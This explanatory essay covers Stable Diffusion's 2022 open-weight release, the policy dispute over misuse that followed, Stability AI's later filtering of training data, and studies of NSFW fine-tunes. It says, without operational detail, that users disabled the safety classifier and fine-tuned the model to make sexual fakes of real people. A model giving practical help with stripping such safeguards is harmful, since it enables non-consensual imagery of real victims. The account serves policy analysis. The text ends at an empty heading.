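# Stable Diffusion's 2022 open-weight release and the dispute over misuse

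## How Stable Diffusion was released, and how that differed from DALL-E 2

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image model, a program that produces a picture from a written description, or prompt. Stability AI, a London start-up, released it on 22 August 2022 for anyone to download, run on their own computers and alter. OpenAI had introduced a comparable model, DALL-E 2, that April, but people could use it only through OpenAI's own service and under rules OpenAI enforced. The contrast set off a public dispute about whether developers should give such models away. About a month after Stable Diffusion's release, Anna Eshoo, a member of the US Congress, asked the White House to act.

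### Weights, and what holding them allows

A text-to-image model learns from captioned pictures. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the images the program produces fit their captions. After training, the weights are for practical purposes the model. Stable Diffusion has about a billion weights, stored in a 4.2-gigabyte file that Willison (2022) called "a binary blob of floating point numbers" in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, a blog post from the week after the release.

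An open-weight release means publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, with or without the training data and code. OpenAI instead chose gated access for DALL-E 2, keeping the weights on its own computers and deciding which user requests to fulfil. This was the cautious norm among large developers in 2022. Google would not release its image model, Imagen, at all, citing "potential risks of misuse", as the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson noted in a piece reprinted by the Taipei Times.

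Unlike a customer of a website, someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machine, where no company can read or refuse their prompts and there is no account to suspend. They can also rewrite the software around the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples so that it becomes good at a particular style, object or face. Olson's column gave the example of a person with a large cache of Donald Trump photographs, who could retrain the model to make far more convincing fakes of him. Within months, a large cache was no longer necessary. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, three MIT researchers who criticised both companies that autumn, put the number of pictures needed at three to five.

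The same freedom quickly led to many harmless inventions. Six days after the release, Willison was already listing a Photoshop plug-in, instructions for running the model on Apple laptops, and a detailed painting that a user had made from a crude sketch of a domed city. He had never managed to get exact compositions out of DALL-E with words alone.

### Why it ran on a home computer

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. VentureBeat's *Stable Diffusion creator Stability AI raises $101M funding to accelerate open-source AI* explains that such a model is trained on images to which random noise has gradually been added, and learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the prompt guiding each step. Doing this on full-size images takes a lot of computation, because a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432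 numbers and the program has to process them again at every step. Latent diffusion avoids most of that computation. One part of the system first learns to compress images into a much smaller array of numbers (the "latent" version) that keeps the important content. The model then removes noise only from the small array, and a decoder expands the result into a full picture once, at the end. At its public release, the model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good gaming card had.

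Training Stable Diffusion took more than 250 high-end processors about a month and cost roughly $600,000, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Few of the people who downloaded the model could have paid for that, but they could use it for little more than the cost of a graphics card.

### OpenAI's controls on DALL-E 2

OpenAI's restrictions started with the training data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how its staff built classifiers for violent and sexual images, ran them over hundreds of millions of captioned pictures and deleted what they flagged. The staff deliberately set the filters to delete too much, and lost about 5 per cent of the data, most of it harmless. They reasoned that they could always teach the model more later, whereas it is "much harder to make the model forget". This reasoning depends on OpenAI alone being able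 to train the model further, which is true only while the weights stay private. The filtering also cut the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14 per cent and of "man" by 6 per cent, and a model trained on the filtered data produced almost only men when asked for a CEO. OpenAI corrected for this by weighting the remaining images differently in training.

Casper and colleagues count ten safeguards for DALL-E 2. OpenAI tested the model internally and had an independent red team try to make it misbehave. It did not release the weights. Applicants had to give an email address, explain why they wanted access, and wait. According to OpenAI (2022), it gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in April. From 18 May it admitted up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list, and on 20 July it began inviting a million.

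OpenAI filtered both what admitted users submitted to DALL-E 2 and the images it generated. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) says that the company rejected uploads containing realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, and that its content policy banned violent, adult and political images. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the ban on political images covered pictures of ballot boxes and protests. Automated systems and human reviewers watched for violations, and OpenAI suspended or banned users who entered too many suspicious prompts.

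The controls seem to have worked, though the evidence is limited. Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05 per cent of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and that reviewers confirmed about 30 per cent of those as violations, or at most about 15 images in 100,000. But the users at that stage were a small, partly hand-picked group, and the figure excludes any violations the systems missed. Casper and colleagues knew of no clear case of anyone getting DALL-E 2 to produce particularly offensive material, but they relied largely on Reddit posts by people who had tried, failed and often lost their accounts.

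OpenAI removed the waiting list for DALL-E 2 on 28 September 2022, when the service had more than 1.5 million active users, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022). OpenAI said stronger filters and new ways of detecting misuse had made this possible. Stable Diffusion had by then been available to download for five weeks, and anyone with a suitable graphics card could run it.

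### From laboratory to public download

Researchers outside Stability AI developed the method behind Stable Diffusion. The project was led by Patrick Esser of Runway, a company working on AI video editing, and Robin Rombach of CompVis, a computer vision group that had moved from Heidelberg to LMU Munich. They built on their own earlier work on latent diffusion. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits them and also acknowledges insights from DALL-E 2, whose method OpenAI had described in a paper while withholding the weights. Stability AI supplied the computing power, from a cluster of 4,000 Nvidia chips. The images came through LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion web images and captions from the German non-profit LAION. Researchers later found child sexual abuse material in the index. Emad Mostaque, the former hedge fund manager who ran Stability AI, described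 the company's role as that of a "catalyst" in the Weights & Biases interview *Emad Mostaque*, and said that the researchers had even chosen the model's name.

Before the release, more than 10,000 people tested the model, and at the time of the launch announcement they were making 1.7 million images a day. Mostaque told Olson that several thousand developers and supporters had debated on the chat service Discord when the model would be safe to release. The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022) reported that by 11 August researchers could request the weights. Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, hosted the files for those the developers approved.

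The approval process did not restrict access for long. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated 17 August and based on a single news report, says that the model reportedly leaked on the message board 4chan, where users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. Casper and colleagues also place the leak a few days before the official release date. The public version differed from the researchers' version by only a few extra training steps, so anyone with an early copy had nearly the same model.

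On 21 August Stability AI's own website for the model, DreamStudio, was open to the public, with restrictions on sexual and violent prompts much like OpenAI's. The next day the company published the model's weights, but it policed prompts only on DreamStudio.

### The licence and the safety classifier

The weights came with a licence called Creative ML OpenRAIL-M, which allows commercial and private use but prohibits certain uses of the model. Willison's examples of prohibited uses are breaking applicable laws, generating false information, discriminating against individuals and giving medical advice. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* told users that ethical and legal use was "your responsibility". Anyone who passed the model on had to include the licence, and anyone who built a service on it had to show the licence to their customers.

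A licence of this kind is enforced through the courts. The licensor would have to learn of a breach, identify the person responsible and decide that a lawsuit was worth the trouble. That is at least feasible against a business that sells images from a website, but mostly not against a person making pictures alone on a home computer, because nobody else knows what they made until they share it, and they can share it under a false name. CSET expected enforcement to be a struggle for this reason. The licence would also have been little direct help to someone who found their own face in a fake, since they were not a party to it and would have had to rely on other law.

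The other safeguard was the safety classifier, a separate program switched on by default in the standard software package. It checked each finished image and blocked those it classified as sexual. It could not check who was in a picture or whether they had agreed to it, and it did not block non-sexual fakes. Olson easily produced "photos" of Boris Johnson dancing with a young woman, Tom Cruise in the ruins of a Ukrainian city, and the Palace of Westminster on fire. She thought most of the Johnson and Cruise images looked fake, but that some might fool a less careful viewer. OpenAI's rules would have stopped the Johnson and Cruise images because they showed celebrities.

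Stability AI presented the classifier as a way to remove images that "may not be desired by the model user", and said that users could readily adjust it. On that description it was a convenience for the user, like a safe-search setting, and it makes sense that the user should be able to turn it off. It could do little to protect anyone else. When a company runs a filter on its own servers, users receive only the images that pass and cannot change the filter. On a home computer, the user controls the whole program and can skip the filter and still get the images. CSET reported that versions without the filter appeared almost at once. Casper and colleagues added that it did not work very well even when left on.

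A developer could try to build the restriction into the weights by removing sexual images from the training data, as OpenAI had done and as Stability AI would do for SD 2.x that November. This kind of restriction is harder to remove than a separate filter, but fine-tuning can restore some of the model's ability to generate such images.

When OpenAI improved a filter on DALL-E 2, the change applied to every user's next request. Stability AI could stop offering Stable Diffusion or publish a safer version, but it could not change or recall the copies people had already downloaded. Each copy was complete, worked independently of the company, and was easy to copy again. Mostaque told Olson within days that developers in Russia had replicated the model. Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion*, a review by a group that rates technology for families, says people can strip out the protections the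 company added in July 2023 or build on an older version that never had them.

### Mostaque's case for openness

Mostaque knew that people would misuse the model and thought he should release it anyway. He objected to gated access mainly because of who would control it. He told Olson that August that he did not want "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto" to control these models. In the Weights & Biases interview, he framed this as a question about public goods and said private companies should "probably not" run the tools that let anyone be creative or get an education.

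Mostaque also argued that people outside rich countries needed open models, which he described as essential for closing the digital divide. Before Stable Diffusion, he and his co-founder had been putting teaching software on tablets in refugee camps. His favourite example, reported by Smith (2023) in *OpenAI’s actions 'fundamentally wrong', says Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque*, was Ukraine, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. He said that if OpenAI were the only supplier of image models, a whole country under attack would have no access to them. He predicted that people in India and Thailand would mostly use his models rather than the gated ones. OpenAI replied that conditions in some countries made it difficult or impossible to provide its technology there in keeping with its mission, and that it was working to add more. The argument about access seems to be the strongest part of Mostaque's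 case, because the exclusion was real and the people shut out had no say in it. However, it is an argument against relying on a few gatekeepers and does not settle whether every model should be open. Mostaque himself told Weights & Biases that only the "benchmark models" needed to be open, and that a model his company planned to build from Bollywood's music archive could stay closed. He also called openness "a great business model", as Stability AI meant to give away the basic model and charge for hosting and customised versions.

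He held that the person who makes an image is responsible for it, and he expected 99 per cent of users to have good intentions. One per cent of a million users would still be ten thousand people. He told Olson that fake pictures were coming anyway, and that the public would learn to assume a shocking image was "probably just created". That doubt may make people harder to deceive, but it does little for a woman whose colleagues are passing round a sexual fake of her, which can humiliate her even if they all know it is false. Holding the maker responsible would help her more, if someone could identify the maker. Under gated access, OpenAI had an email address and a record of suspicious prompts to start from, while Stability AI had neither for someone running the model at home.

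## Rep. Eshoo's letter and the arguments of autumn 2022

Eshoo, a California Democrat whose district included Palo Alto, wrote to Jake Sullivan, the National Security Advisor, and Alondra Nelson, who was leading the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The "NSA" in headlines about the letter refers to Sullivan's title, not the National Security Agency. Ryan Khurana answered her on 10 October in *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, and dated her appeal to 22 September. That may be the day she announced the letter rather than the day she sent it, because the copy kept by Vote Smart, an archive of politicians' statements, is undated, and she announced a second letter that autumn a week after sending it. Khurana mentioned no answer from the White House.

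### Eshoo's evidence

Eshoo complained that Stability AI had released the model "without any hard restrictions", that people had immediately misused it, and that the company knew or should have known they would. She wrote that people had posted Stable Diffusion pictures of violently beaten Asian women in online chat rooms. She cited reports of several 4chan threads of pornography made with the model, some of it showing real people. She also quoted a message from Mostaque on the model's Discord server, telling anyone who wanted NSFW or offensive pictures to "make it on your own GPUs when the model is released". According to Eshoo, he then listed the GPUs, or graphics processors, that could run the model.

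There is other evidence of early misuse. TechCrunch reported on it within a week of the release, in the article used as the source for the AI Incident Database's entry on 4chan. Casper and colleagues noted that autumn that Reddit had banned several forums for AI-generated pornography under its rules against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent. None of this evidence shows how common misuse was.

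Eshoo treated the Discord message as directions for misuse, which seems a stretch. It can be read at least as naturally as an instruction to keep NSFW and offensive pictures off the company's own servers. Many such pictures are legal, and telling people which hardware a program needs is ordinary advice. The message is much better evidence for her other charge, that Mostaque knew how the model would be used, because he was telling users before the release where to make the pictures he did not want on his own service.

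Eshoo had no case to cite for her most serious claim. She wrote that the extent of illegal use was "unknowable" because people could run the model privately, yet it was "both plausible and probable" that users had already made pornographic images of real people under 18 and that a market for them existed. She was right that nobody could count what people made at home, so a lack of reports could not show that nothing was happening. But that does not make any particular harm probable. Her inference had to rest on the model's known ability to make sexual pictures of real people, and on the fact that some people have always sought out abuse imagery. It held up as a forecast, since Common Sense Media (2024) reported that people had used Stable Diffusion to create lifelike images of child sexual abuse and had sold them online. That report does not settle whether a market already existed in September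 2022, a month after the release.

The weakest claim in the letter is that Stability AI "took no discernable steps" against misuse before the release. Eshoo herself described two: licence terms that did not allow illegal content, and a safety classifier that she said users could easily get round. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion Is the Most Important AI Art Model Ever* called the licence "safety-centric" at the time. Eshoo could have defended the narrower claim that the steps did not work. Casper and colleagues said roughly this when they called the company's measures "mostly-ineffective". The two claims lead to different remedies. If a company has done nothing, a government can require the usual precautions. If it took some of them and they failed because users held the weights, requiring more would achieve little, and the decision that matters is whether to publish the weights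 at all.

Eshoo also listed what people could make with Stable Diffusion but not with DALL-E 2: propaganda, violent imagery, pornography, disinformation and pictures that might infringe corporate copyright. She was judging the model by OpenAI's own rules, which were much stricter than the law.

She also suggested that Stability AI had released the model soon after training it in order to attract investors. VentureBeat reported that the company raised $101 million that October. This fits her account, but it fits Mostaque's equally well, since he had said openly that giving the model away was good for business. Stability AI also did not make the release decision alone, since it later said that its exclusive control of development began in late 2022.

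### The request for export controls

Eshoo praised Stability AI's "overall objective of democratizing access to AI" and pointed to her own legislation to plan a national research cloud, which would give researchers shared computing and other resources for building and testing AI. She thought the cloud might reduce the incentive to release unsafe models. Mostaque also spoke of democratizing AI, but he meant that anyone should be able to have the model, whereas Eshoo wanted more people to be able to study AI with public support.

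Eshoo justified government control by comparing AI models with nuclear information and materials, which can produce both energy and "horrible atrocities". The comparison with materials is poor because enriched uranium is scarce, very hard to make and possible for inspectors to count, whereas anyone can easily copy a 4.2-gigabyte file. Nuclear information is a closer match, since it also copies easily, but a government has to restrict it before someone publishes it. Stable Diffusion had already been public for a month, so export controls could at most have affected later releases. Eshoo did ask for action on models "similar in kind" as well as on this one.

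Eshoo wanted Sullivan and Nelson to use any powers they had, including export controls, and to brief her office on what further powers the executive branch might need. The request for a briefing suggests she was not sure the existing powers were enough.

They probably were not. US controls on dual-use items, those with both civilian and military uses, come mainly from the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations. These can require a licence to send goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, but they mostly exclude what is already public. The rule appears in *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Unclassified software or technology counts as published, and so falls outside the regulations, once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a website open to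 the public is one of the listed ways to do so.

The publication rule fairly describes what happened on 22 August. The OpenRAIL-M licence limited what people did with the model but left them free to give copies to anyone, though a lawyer might have argued that having to include the licence's terms with each copy was a restriction. *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023), a neighbouring rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, was a second obstacle. It excludes software that comes from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish, which might have covered the Munich group's part of the work. The same edition dates the publication rule's latest amendment to January 2020, so the rule already applied when Eshoo wrote.

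The publication rule has exceptions. Some encryption software remains controlled even after publication, as do files posted online that a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun. To meet Eshoo's request, the Commerce Department could in principle have written a similar exception for the weights of certain AI models. It would then have had to define an unsafe model, which Eshoo had not done. That is harder than defining a gun file, because the same weights can produce both sexual fakes and book illustrations.

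Export controls were poorly suited to the harms Eshoo described. A student in Ohio who makes a sexual fake of a classmate is not exporting anything. Controls could have helped that classmate only indirectly, by stopping developers from posting weights on the open internet, where foreigners could download them. Stability AI was also a London company working with researchers in Germany, so part of the release may have been beyond the reach of American controls. Ben Brooks, a former head of public policy at Stability AI, later argued on a Lawfare podcast that if the United States cut off the flow of open technology, other countries would supply it instead. The Commerce Department eventually placed export controls on two Anthropic models, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), but the company had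 kept the weights of both private.

On 18 October 2022 Eshoo wrote to the same two offices again, this time about biosecurity. According to DataGuidance's *Congresswoman Eshoo sends letter to the NSA and OSTP on AI* (2022), she cited her Stable Diffusion letter to argue that models released without safeguards can cause real harm, and warned that people could easily redirect AI built for drug discovery to design lethal molecules. Export controls suit this worry better, since a weapon can be used across borders and the possible harm is closer in scale to the nuclear comparison. But Stable Diffusion is limited evidence for it. The release showed that a developer would publish a model with weak safeguards and that people would misuse it, but an image generator produces the finished product, while someone with a design for a toxic molecule still has to make it. Eshoo later sponsored a bill on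 the subject, announced in Vote Smart's *Reps. Eshoo, Crenshaw Introduce Bill to Address AI Threats on Biosecurity*. She did not support every restriction on AI. In 2024 she joined other Democrats in urging a veto of California's SB 1047, as reported in Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

### Khurana's reply: punish the user

Khurana was chief of staff at WOMBO.ai, a generative AI company, so he had a commercial interest in the outcome. He argued that the law should punish people after they use a general-purpose tool illegally, and restrict the tool only if its makers built it to do harm. People also misuse Photoshop, iMovie and the internet, but few argue that the internet should have gatekeepers. Usually only the user knows what a picture is for, so restricting release burdens everyone to hinder a few. It also blocks uses nobody has thought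 of yet. He added that the First Amendment protects much offensive and pornographic speech, so the government could not have banned everything on Eshoo's list.

He pointed to some early benefits. In less than two months, he wrote, developers had built a "plethora" of products on Stability AI's filtered online service, and people working from the released code had rebuilt many of DALL-E 2's features at much lower cost. *Text-to-Image Generation and the Path to Truly Open AI*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, also praised the release. Its writer, who draws pandas for a young daughter but not very well, could now ask her what she wanted a panda to be doing and produce the picture.

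In 2022, people who misused the model often could not be punished because the law did not prohibit what they had done. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, in a longer version of their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that a few US states had made it a crime to disclose sexual deepfakes, and that police had told some victims to "go offline". A reader there cited a British government report that favoured banning the sharing of such images but not their creation. Khurana acknowledged "legitimate enforcement questions" and hoped that the same technology would help to detect illegal pictures and prove which images were authentic. Such tools would help most where the harm depends on people believing the fake. His position would have been considerably stronger if he had also called for laws against NCII.

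His exception for tools made to do harm also goes further than he seems to have noticed. Although it would not cover Stable Diffusion itself, it could well cover someone who fine-tunes the model to make sexual images of a particular woman and uploads the result for others, since the fine-tuned version has hardly any other purpose.

### Casper and colleagues: OpenAI was to blame too

Eshoo presented OpenAI as the company that had acted responsibly, but Casper and colleagues thought that OpenAI and Stability AI shared the blame. OpenAI had shown that such a model was possible and had described much of the method in a paper, which made it easier for others to fund and build a version without OpenAI's controls. Stable Diffusion was released less than five months after the DALL-E 2 paper of 13 April. Casper and colleagues argued that OpenAI should have expected this because others had already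 imitated its language model GPT-3. Yet OpenAI's long report on DALL-E 2's risks barely mentioned imitation, apart from a remark that the model might "accelerate both the positive and negative uses" of image generation.

The argument is stronger on foresight than on cause. Stability AI acknowledged its debt to DALL-E 2, but Rombach and Esser had been working on latent diffusion before OpenAI's paper appeared, so the essay is not quite fair to call Stable Diffusion a "copycat". Without DALL-E 2, they might have arrived at much the same model a little later, or with less money behind them. The essay does show that DALL-E 2 was less closed than Eshoo's contrast implied, since OpenAI had withheld the weights but published the ideas. In a law review article, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) criticise sorting AI systems into "open" and "closed" as a dangerous oversimplification.

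Casper and colleagues proposed three principles for developers:

- **Scoping of function.** Developers should build models for narrow purposes, and a model should stay narrow, so that users cannot easily fine-tune it for something harmful. In the shorter version of the essay they added that if restrictions on a general model cannot work in practice, nobody should develop or release it.
- **Limitations for access.** Developers should restrict who can use a model and what they can do with it. The weakest point decides how accessible the model really is, and they counted a paper with the training details as such a point.
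- **Complete cost/benefit analysis.** Developers should set out all the possible harms and benefits, and argue honestly that the benefits are greater.

Stable Diffusion fails the first two almost by design, as would most general-purpose models with open weights. The access principle also hinders science, because researchers rely on published methods to check and build on each other's work.

Most of the argument under the essay was about harms and benefits. Casper and colleagues had written that they knew of no "fundamental social benefits" of general image generators apart from entertainment, which did not outweigh the harm to victims of sexual deepfakes. One commenter answered that someone in the 1910s could have dismissed film as mere entertainment that propagandists would abuse. He also complained that the essay did not estimate how many people the models would harm, and said that keeping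 image generators off the internet would require an unjustified intrusion on it. One of the essay's writers replied that film had obvious uses in education and communication, and that a 2019 study had already found about 15,000 deepfakes online. Another reader pointed out that society does not restrict cameras because some people use them for voyeurism. He took no position on deepfakes and said only that someone should weigh the harms and benefits. The commenters had the stronger argument about benefits, since the essay hardly tried to count them. But their objection does not refute the principle that developers should weigh harms and benefits before a release, and neither company had published an assessment that took the likely copies into account.

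The writers said they did not want government bans. They looked instead to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which had forced Google to adopt a privacy programme after its Buzz network exposed users' contacts in 2010. The FTC's power suited the problem better than export controls because it deals with harm to people inside the country. But the writers recognised that the FTC usually acts after the damage is done, and that in the Buzz case it relied on privacy promises that Google had broken. OpenAI and Stability AI had promised nothing about how their models would behave and had put the responsibility on users. For people already harmed, they endorsed proposals by the law professor Danielle Citron to let victims sue under a pseudonym and let courts order platforms to remove the images.

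### The facts in dispute

Much of the dispute was about values, but some of it depended on facts that nobody had established in the autumn of 2022. Khurana's comparison with Photoshop works only if the release added little to what people could already do, a quantity now usually called marginal risk. Sexual deepfakes were not new, and Casper and colleagues cited an estimate that 96 per cent of deepfake videos online were pornographic. But they thought the new models were to Photoshop as an assault rifle is to a musket, because the older methods needed skill, time or many pictures of the victim. Olson had made a milder version of the point in an August column in the Taipei Times, writing that Photoshop might still produce the better fake of a politician, but Stable Diffusion was free and anyone could keep generating pictures until one was convincing. A reader who had used the model for a week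 disagreed, and found realistic fakes so slow to make that Photoshop was probably easier. One of the essay's writers granted that the simple interfaces were not especially worrying and pointed instead to newer add-ons for altering real photographs and for fine-tuning on a few pictures of one person. Both may have been right, since the tools were improving by the week. Settling the question would have required counting fakes and victims before and after the release and finding out which tools people had used.

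They also disagreed about whether a delay would have helped. Khurana argued that the low cost of Stable Diffusion proved a developer no longer needed great wealth to build such a model. If he was right, stopping one company would have delayed such models by only a few months. Casper and colleagues agreed that generators for offensive content were "probably always inevitable" but answered "not this soon", arguing that extra time would let regulation and safety research catch up. That holds only if lawmakers and researchers use the time. A year's delay would have helped victims a lot if legislatures had spent it passing laws against NCII, and very little otherwise. The weights might not have stayed secret for a year anyway, since they leaked within days of going to approved researchers.

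The last uncertainty was whether any safeguard could survive once people had the weights. Eshoo thought the safety classifier useless because users could remove it, and Khurana did not really contest this. He counted the freedom to remove filters among the reasons people had been able to build so much. A safeguard inside the weights, such as training without sexual images, might last longer. If it proved hard to undo by fine-tuning, developers could publish weights and still prevent much of the abuse. Otherwise, under Casper and colleagues' first principle, they should not release a general image model at all.

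## What Stability AI changed, and what later counts of misuse show

After the first release, Stability AI tried to hold back the next version of the model, but one of its partners published it anyway. In November 2022, three months after the first release, the company tried to build a safeguard into the weights.

### The dispute over version 1.5

The model that people downloaded in August was version 1.4. Stability AI had promised users version 1.5, the same model with further training, but had not published it by mid-October. On 20 October Runway, which had helped develop the original, put version 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove the files. Hugging Face employee julien-c told users in the public discussion *Legal issue(s)* that Stability AI regarded the files as a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach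 and that the model continued the work of Esser and Rombach. He also thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation". Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request.

Stability AI gave safety as its reason for the delay, although the takedown request was about ownership. Daniel Jeffries, its chief information officer, wrote in a public post that regulators and the public had told the company to focus more on security. Several users in the Hugging Face discussion blamed Eshoo's letter, then about a month old. One thought the delay was pointless because people already had version 1.4 and had quickly learned to turn off its safety classifier. He predicted that fewer people would upgrade if Stability AI restricted later versions.

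Another user argued that Runway could not have stolen the model, because the OpenRAIL-M licence irrevocably lets anyone distribute altered versions. That argument seems too broad, since permission to share a version you have received does not oblige a developer to hand over its next one. But Runway already had a copy and a fair claim to have helped make it, so Stability AI could delay a release only if its partners agreed. The company soon stopped depending on them. Brooks (2023) told a US Senate committee that Stability AI had taken over exclusive development of Stable Diffusion in 2022.

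### SD 2.0 and the filtered training data

According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company trained SD 2.0 on a subset of LAION-5B selected for attractive images, after removing adult content with LAION's own NSFW filter. OpenAI had done much the same for DALL-E 2. Users could not simply switch off Stability AI's filtering of the training data, as they could the safety classifier.

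Mostaque said he was trying to prevent child abuse imagery, not to censor sexual images as such. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that he told users on Discord that an open model could not contain both children and sexual content, so one had to be removed. His concern was reasonable because image models combine things they have learned separately, and so may be able to produce a kind of picture that appeared nowhere in their training data. Some users had already created child abuse images with the first version, according to AIhub (2022).

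Stability AI could instead have removed images of children from the training data. Cretu, Kireev and colleagues later tested this kind of filtering in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses* (December 2025) and concluded that current methods gave limited protection when a company kept the model's weights private and none when it published them.

Many users were angry about SD 2.0, and some accused Stability AI of censorship. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money on Kickstarter for models without restrictions. Mostaque answered that anyone who wanted sexual content could fine-tune it back in, and that no critic had explained why a company should publish a model containing both sexual content and children. The first answer weakens the second, because a model with sexual content fine-tuned back in contains both again. At best, the filter made misuse harder until someone fine-tuned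 such a model and shared it.

Mostaque seems to have accepted this. He compared the model to a pizza base to which the community could add its own toppings, and said that adding content to a model was much easier than removing it. OpenAI had reasoned the same way about DALL-E 2, but only OpenAI could decide what to add to that model.

Users also complained that SD 2.0 was worse at depicting celebrities and no longer responded properly to the names of popular artists such as Greg Rutkowski, who had publicly objected to people copying his style with AI. Mostaque said Stability AI had not removed these artists' work. It had replaced the text encoder, the component that converts a prompt into numbers that guide the image. OpenAI had trained the old encoder on data full of celebrities and artists, and LAION had trained the new one on data with far fewer. Fortune (2022) called it reasonable to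 assume that Stability AI also wanted to avoid lawsuits. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* predicted that developers would not rush to adopt SD 2.0, despite its technical superiority.

The filter had also removed many ordinary photographs. Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company made version 2.1 by training the model further on data filtered less aggressively, though still without adult content. Users had warned in October that a model would never draw clothed bodies well unless it had seen naked ones. The company nevertheless reported better anatomy in version 2.1, which suggests that the wrongly deleted photographs were a large part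 of the problem.

Stability AI released SDXL on 26 July 2023. Its main noise-removing network had 2.6 billion weights, up from about 860 million, and the pictures were visibly better. The company did not say whether it had filtered the training data for sexual content, and its apparent retreat from the SD 2.0 policy figured in a 2026 lawsuit.

### What was in LAION-5B

Stability AI had drawn its training images from an index that contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) reported an audit he had begun around September at the Stanford Internet Observatory. Most American institutions may not legally view such images, so researchers often compare pictures' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse material, according to a news story kept by the AI Incident Database. Thiel's team worked with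 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and other organisations. They identified more than 3,200 suspected images, or about one in every 1.8 million entries, according to DailyAI's *Stanford researchers identify illicit child imagery in the LAION dataset* (2023). 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) put the confirmed number at just over 1,000. Fingerprints mainly catch images that somebody has already identified, so the true number was probably higher. LAION withdrew the index at once and republished it in August 2024 with thousands of links removed.

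The audit does not establish how many of these images Stable Diffusion learned from. According to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023), Stability AI said that it had filtered LAION's data before training. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford group thought the images probably influenced what AI tools could produce, and that they compounded the abuse of real victims, some of whom appeared repeatedly. The harm to victims is a good enough reason to remove the images. Removing them would not deal with Mostaque's problem, though, because a model might still combine what it had learned from innocent pictures of children and legal pictures of adults.

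### Did filtering reduce misuse?

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared the three generations of Stable Diffusion on Civitai, the most popular site for sharing models fine-tuned to make sexual content. Casper had criticized the 2022 release. For each generation, the researchers divided the number of models that Civitai users had built on it and tagged as NSFW by the number of other models. The third column below is calculated from their two published figures.

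| Generation | NSFW-tagged models | Other models (calculated) | Ratio of NSFW to other |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.x | 37,075 | about 75,700 | 0.49 |
| SD 2.x | 186 | about 930 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | about 27,600 | 0.69 |

They also searched Civitai's images for three explicit terms and found at least 179,345 results for SD 1.x and 300,000 for SDXL, but only 128 for SD 2.x. Kamachee and colleagues call data filtering in Stable Diffusion "a notable empirical success story".

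The number of NSFW models on Civitai fell about 200-fold from SD 1.x to SD 2.x, mostly because people built far fewer models of any kind on SD 2.x. The number of other models fell about 81-fold, from 75,700 to 930, while the ratio of NSFW models to other models fell only about 2.5-fold, from 0.49 to 0.20. If people had built as many other models on SD 2.x as on SD 1.x, and the ratio had still been 0.20, Civitai would have had about 15,000 NSFW models for SD 2.x instead of 186.

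Filtering may also have caused that. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who said people had abandoned SD 2.0 because it could not generate NSFW content. But another user also listed celebrities and artists among its weaknesses, and those two weaknesses came from the new text encoder. The early version was also bad at generating people, and people who had learned to write prompts for SD 1.x had to relearn how. The counts don't distinguish between these causes, and the researchers say that changes in the model's design or the community's preferences may have contributed.

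Even if filtering explains the whole drop, people may not have made fewer abusive images, because they could keep using SD 1.5. Thiel wrote at the end of 2023 that SD 1.5 was still the most popular model for explicit imagery because users disliked the more heavily filtered versions. Someone who switched from SD 2.0 to SD 1.5 would drop out of the SD 2.x column but could still make the same images.

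NSFW content is also only a proxy for abuse. Much of it is legal and shows nobody real, while a model trained on one woman's holiday photographs may carry no NSFW tag. Kamachee and colleagues assume that a model's popularity for sexual content in general helps indicate its use for non-consensual intimate imagery. That is plausible for comparing models, since both uses rely on the same abilities, but 37,075 is not a count of abusive models.

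### A cleaner model with worse descendants

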